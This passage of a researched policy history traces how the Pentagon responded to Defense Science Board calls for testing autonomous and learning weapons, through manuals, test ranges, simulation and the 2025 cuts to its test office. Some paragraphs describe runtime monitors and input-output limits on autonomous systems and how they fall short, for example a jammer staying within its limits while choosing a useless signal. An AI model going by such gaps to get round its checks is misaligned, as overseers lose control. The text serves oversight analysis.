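The 2012 task force asked for a new research programme in one part of its report but only for a review of existing programmes in another. The best evidence of a response comes from the group that coordinated the Pentagon's autonomy research. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), by the group's leader, begins with the Board's report and lists new test techniques among the Board's recommendations. It then describes the group's own testing work in almost the same words, as a search for techniques that "focus on the unique challenges of autonomy".

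The group wanted developers to write requirements precise enough to test, and to gather evidence of sound decisions during design. It wanted testers to carry results from research into developmental and operational testing. It also wanted engineers to build safety arguments that later programmes could reuse, and software that monitors a machine in operation and corrects it before it does harm.

Monitoring software offers a way around the problem of ten million combinations. For example, a simple program can monitor a drone's complicated route planner and take control whenever the drone is about to enter forbidden airspace. Testers can check the simple program thoroughly and no longer have to predict every route. But the monitor can only enforce limits that somebody has written down in advance, so it can't determine whether the drone should have flown home or kept circling.

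The budget request for fiscal year 2015 included $149 million for autonomy research. Young (2016), in *Autonomy Test & Evaluation Verification & Validation (ATEVV) Challenge Area*, reported that only 6 to 9 per cent of autonomy development focused on new test methods, which would be roughly $9 million to $13 million of that request. Young was one of three chairs of the testing group, which had published a research strategy in 2015 and identified 18 projects.

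The Pentagon was also funding a study of whether a machine could be licensed task by task, as a human operator is. The group planned no further work on the idea. A few months later, in its second study, the Board called for research on a very similar one.

Work on test methods continued, for example at the Institute for Defense Analyses (2018), a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon. The department came close to the review that the 2012 task force wanted and started a small version of the research programme.

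### Test ranges

The 2012 task force also expected the department to need better ranges. Such a range would let a drone leave its planned path safely and would record what the drone perceived when it did. Young said in a briefing that the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the ranges, hired the Georgia Tech Research Institute to study how autonomy would affect test infrastructure. He also quoted the Board's 2012 report, but on a different recommendation, so the briefing is only weak evidence that the report led to the range study.

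The Board returned to the subject twelve years later in *Test and Evaluation* (2024), a study that Congress had requested. A new task force estimated that the Pentagon's test ranges had a backlog of about $6.5 billion in unfunded construction. The department was spending slightly more than $100 million a year on such projects, and at that rate clearing the backlog would take about 65 years.

That backlog isn't specific to autonomy. The task force did find progress in using autonomous platforms and satellites to collect test data, but that is different from testing the autonomous machines themselves.

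### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012, four months after the Board's first report, and revised it in 2023. *Operational Testing and Autonomy* (Holcomb, 2016) explains that the original version gave the Director the main responsibility for overseeing the development of test standards, including standards for testing after the first full operational test.

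The Director also had to judge whether weapons on his oversight list had been tested enough in realistic conditions, with an enemy trying to interfere. The aim was to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, including attacks on the wrong target and loss of control.

"Minimise" leaves a lot to the Director's judgement. Testers can estimate a weapon's failure rate, but somebody still has to decide whether it's acceptable. The 300 clean drone flights in the earlier example are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 1 per cent. At that rate, a weapon that made 1,000 decisions to fire during a war would get about ten of them wrong.

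Holcomb traced the Director's duties to the directive and to federal law, and did not mention the Board. He described a standard operational test, in which an ordinary unit faces an opposing force. This is a good way to find out whether an enemy can trick a machine, but it covers only the version used in the test.

### A method for software that learns

In Recommendation 3 of the 2016 study, the Board asked the Director for a new way of testing software that learns. With a finished method, testers would know what to retest after the software changes, how much of the old evidence still counts, and how to score a decision when the correct answer has changed.

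In March 2015, before the Board raised the problem, Bornstein listed the lack of a way to assess systems that "learn and alter behavior over time" among the field's enduring gaps. The Director's office later sponsored research on testing AI and continuously changing systems, including the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023).

Formal rules followed on 9 December 2024, eight and a half years after the Board's study. Douglas Schmidt, then the Director, approved a general policy on operational testing, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), and a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoD Manual 5000.101. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers must:

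- evaluate the AI model as part of the whole system, including the people who use it
- keep a separate set of test data that includes situations unlike those in the training data, and enlarge it over time
- find out whether an enemy can fool the model or corrupt its data
- assess how well users can predict the system's actions, including when it goes beyond its expected limits
- support monitoring of the system after it enters service.

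Programme managers must give testers access to the training data. They must also set the criteria that will trigger new tests after fielding.

These rules cover much of what the Board wanted, especially repeated testing and the threat of enemies feeding the software misleading data. The manual also tells testers to describe unexpected behaviour that emerges as a system learns from its surroundings. But it leaves each programme to decide how large a change should trigger a new test, and it postpones rules for reinforcement learning and generative AI.

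The manual's standard measures, such as accuracy, require testers to know the right answers. The Board's hardest case was software whose right answers change with context and experience, and the manual has no general method for scoring it.

Monitoring a system in service is difficult for the same reason. Suppose a drone identifies 95 per cent of vehicles correctly, and that falls to 90 per cent after the enemy repaints its trucks. If testers wanted an 80 per cent chance of noticing the fall, with no more than a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, they would need between 150 and 200 sightings for which somebody had confirmed what the vehicle was.

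Testers can get an earlier warning by checking whether the drone's pictures have started to differ from its training data, a change called data drift. The manual tells testers to make sure they can detect drift in time. But pictures can change without making the drone less accurate, so drift is a reason to run more tests to see whether accuracy has fallen.

Schmidt's office based the manual on federal law and earlier directives, including 3000.09. The office did not credit the Board in the requirements, so the manual is evidence that the Pentagon acted on the problem, but not that it acted because of Recommendation 3.

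### Testing throughout a system's life

In Recommendation 4, the Board asked for testing that starts early and continues after fielding. The Department of Defense now has written guidance on this. The Director's manual covers operational testing during service, and in February and September 2025 the department published guidebooks on developmental testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. To carry out the recommendation fully, programmes would also have to involve testers early and pay for tests after fielding.

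The Board's 2024 task force thought the usual testing practice was still too rigid. It wrote that testing tied to programme milestones "will be unsuccessful" for AI in a fast-changing environment. But it didn't think every AI system needed a new approach, and gave three examples to show why.

Software that recognises enemy tanks may need few updates, because tanks change slowly. The task force considered existing test processes "generally adequate" for it. Equipment that protects troops from roadside bombs may need an update within days or hours, as bomb-makers change their methods. For these urgent updates, most of the testing would be automated, and a human tester would review the overall results.

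An electronic-warfare system may have to adapt during a fight, faster than people can react. Nobody can test each new version before it's used, so the Defense Science Board recommended setting limits on the system's inputs and outputs that testers would check before deployment. The system should also alert its operators when it receives data unlike anything in its training.

This is more precise than the Board's 2016 position that existing methods were inadequate for learning software. How much those methods have to change depends on how quickly the software must adapt. But the limits have the same weakness as the monitoring software Bornstein's group wanted. A jammer could stay within its permitted frequencies and power and still choose a useless signal.

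Wider purchasing policy has been slower to change. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's test policies in December 2025. In an August 2026 letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of Congress wrote that GAO had found practices such as involving testers early largely missing from the policies that govern most weapons spending. They also wrote that the Pentagon had not addressed any of GAO's 13 recommendations.

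### A simulation strategy for each programme

In Recommendation 5, the Board asked the Under Secretary for acquisition to require a simulation strategy covering each system's whole life. The Director's 2024 manual requires part of this. Test plans for AI-enabled and autonomous systems must include simulation and explain how testers will check that it's realistic.

The Board's 2024 task force made a similar request, asking the acquisition office to direct programmes to develop and deliver simulation tools. It also found that programme offices and testers were often unprepared to work with such tools. This suggests that the department had not fully carried out Recommendation 5 by then.

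The task force found one major success, the Joint Simulation Environment for the F-35 fighter. Pilots in simulated cockpits can face more threats than an open-air range can provide. Engineers checked the simulator by repeating real flights in it and comparing the results, and the Air Force's operational test agency approved it for testing. A human pilot still made the decisions in these tests, so they provide little evidence of how well simulation can predict an autonomous machine's choices.

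Simulation doesn't always save money. For the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford*, a simulated shock trial was projected to cost about three times as much as a real one. The Defense Science Board concluded that live tests would remain necessary.

### Cuts to the Director's office

The Pentagon has since reorganised the offices that the Board addressed, and by 2024 two officials had replaced the Under Secretary for acquisition. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing and the ranges, while the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment oversees weapons programmes. The 2012 requests for research and better ranges now mainly concern the research office, and Recommendation 5 mainly concerns the acquisition office.

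The 2024 task force considered putting all test oversight under one official. It recommended keeping the existing offices, because a merger was unlikely to speed up testing and would take away the Director's independence.

Nine months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth kept the Director's office separate but made it much smaller. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memo dated 27 May, limited the staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. It also ended contractor support, though the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days. Hegseth appointed Carroll Quade, a Navy test official, to perform the Director's duties.

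Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

Sources differ on how many staff the testing office had before the cut. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 people, including 82 civilians. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The letter from members of Congress gives 126, citing GAO. All three report that the cut left 30 civilian positions, and by GAO's count, the department later restored some.

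The Director's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Based on GAO's staff table, there were about three programmes per civilian position before the staff cut and nearly six just after it. With 45 positions and a list of the same length, there would be just under four. These averages are crude because they count administrative staff and leave out contractors.

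Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. The halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests.

The Pentagon's argument is somewhat persuasive, because the services run their own operational tests. The Director's staff approve the plans and analyse the results, so cutting the staff doesn't in itself cancel any tests. But independent analysis is most valuable when a service is too optimistic, as the Navy was about its mine-hunting vehicle. Learning software would also give the staff more to review, since each important update might need new evidence.

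Critics doubt that the office can still do its legal duty. POGO, a watchdog group, questioned in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* how the office would oversee every major programme. The members of Congress asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts and wrote that, as of May 2026, the department had given no justification for them. They also objected that the Director's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from the office's website by 31 July. Outsiders had used those reports to check how weapons performed.

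The services can also buy weapons through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, which the Director's staff worried they could use to avoid some tests. Only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on the Director's list in February 2026, according to Senator Warren's office. An autonomous weapon bought this way might therefore get no review from the Director.

### New laws and policies in 2026

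Congress responded to the cuts by telling the Secretary, in its defence act for fiscal year 2026, to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties. The members of Congress argued in August that the department wasn't meeting this requirement. In June the Director's office was still analysing whether its staff matched its workload.

Other policies have put more pressure on testers. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes a January 2026 AI strategy that created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements not set by statute. The board could not remove the Director's legal power to approve operational test plans for major programmes, but it might be able to waive parts of the 2024 manual that rest only on department policy.

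The strategy also requires the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers needed to go, but they warn that operators won't trust a model if nobody has worked out how it fails. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance, which includes showing that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars. It didn't make any office responsible for assurance or direct any funding to it.

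The Pentagon's chief AI office, which issues test guidance for AI, also has staffing problems. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports GAO's finding that the office had filled only three of its ten responsible-AI positions as of February 2026. Under the 2024 manual, testers are to use the department's toolkit for responsible AI.

The Defense Science Board has merged into the Science, Technology and Innovation Board. Two of the new board's 18 listed members were on the Defense Science Board at the time of its 2024 study. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering chooses the new board's topics each year, so any review of the old recommendations would depend on that official asking for one.

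The Pentagon is preparing to use many more autonomous machines. It wants a new command for them to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The main deadlines in the article concern the commander, military careers and new legal powers, not testing.
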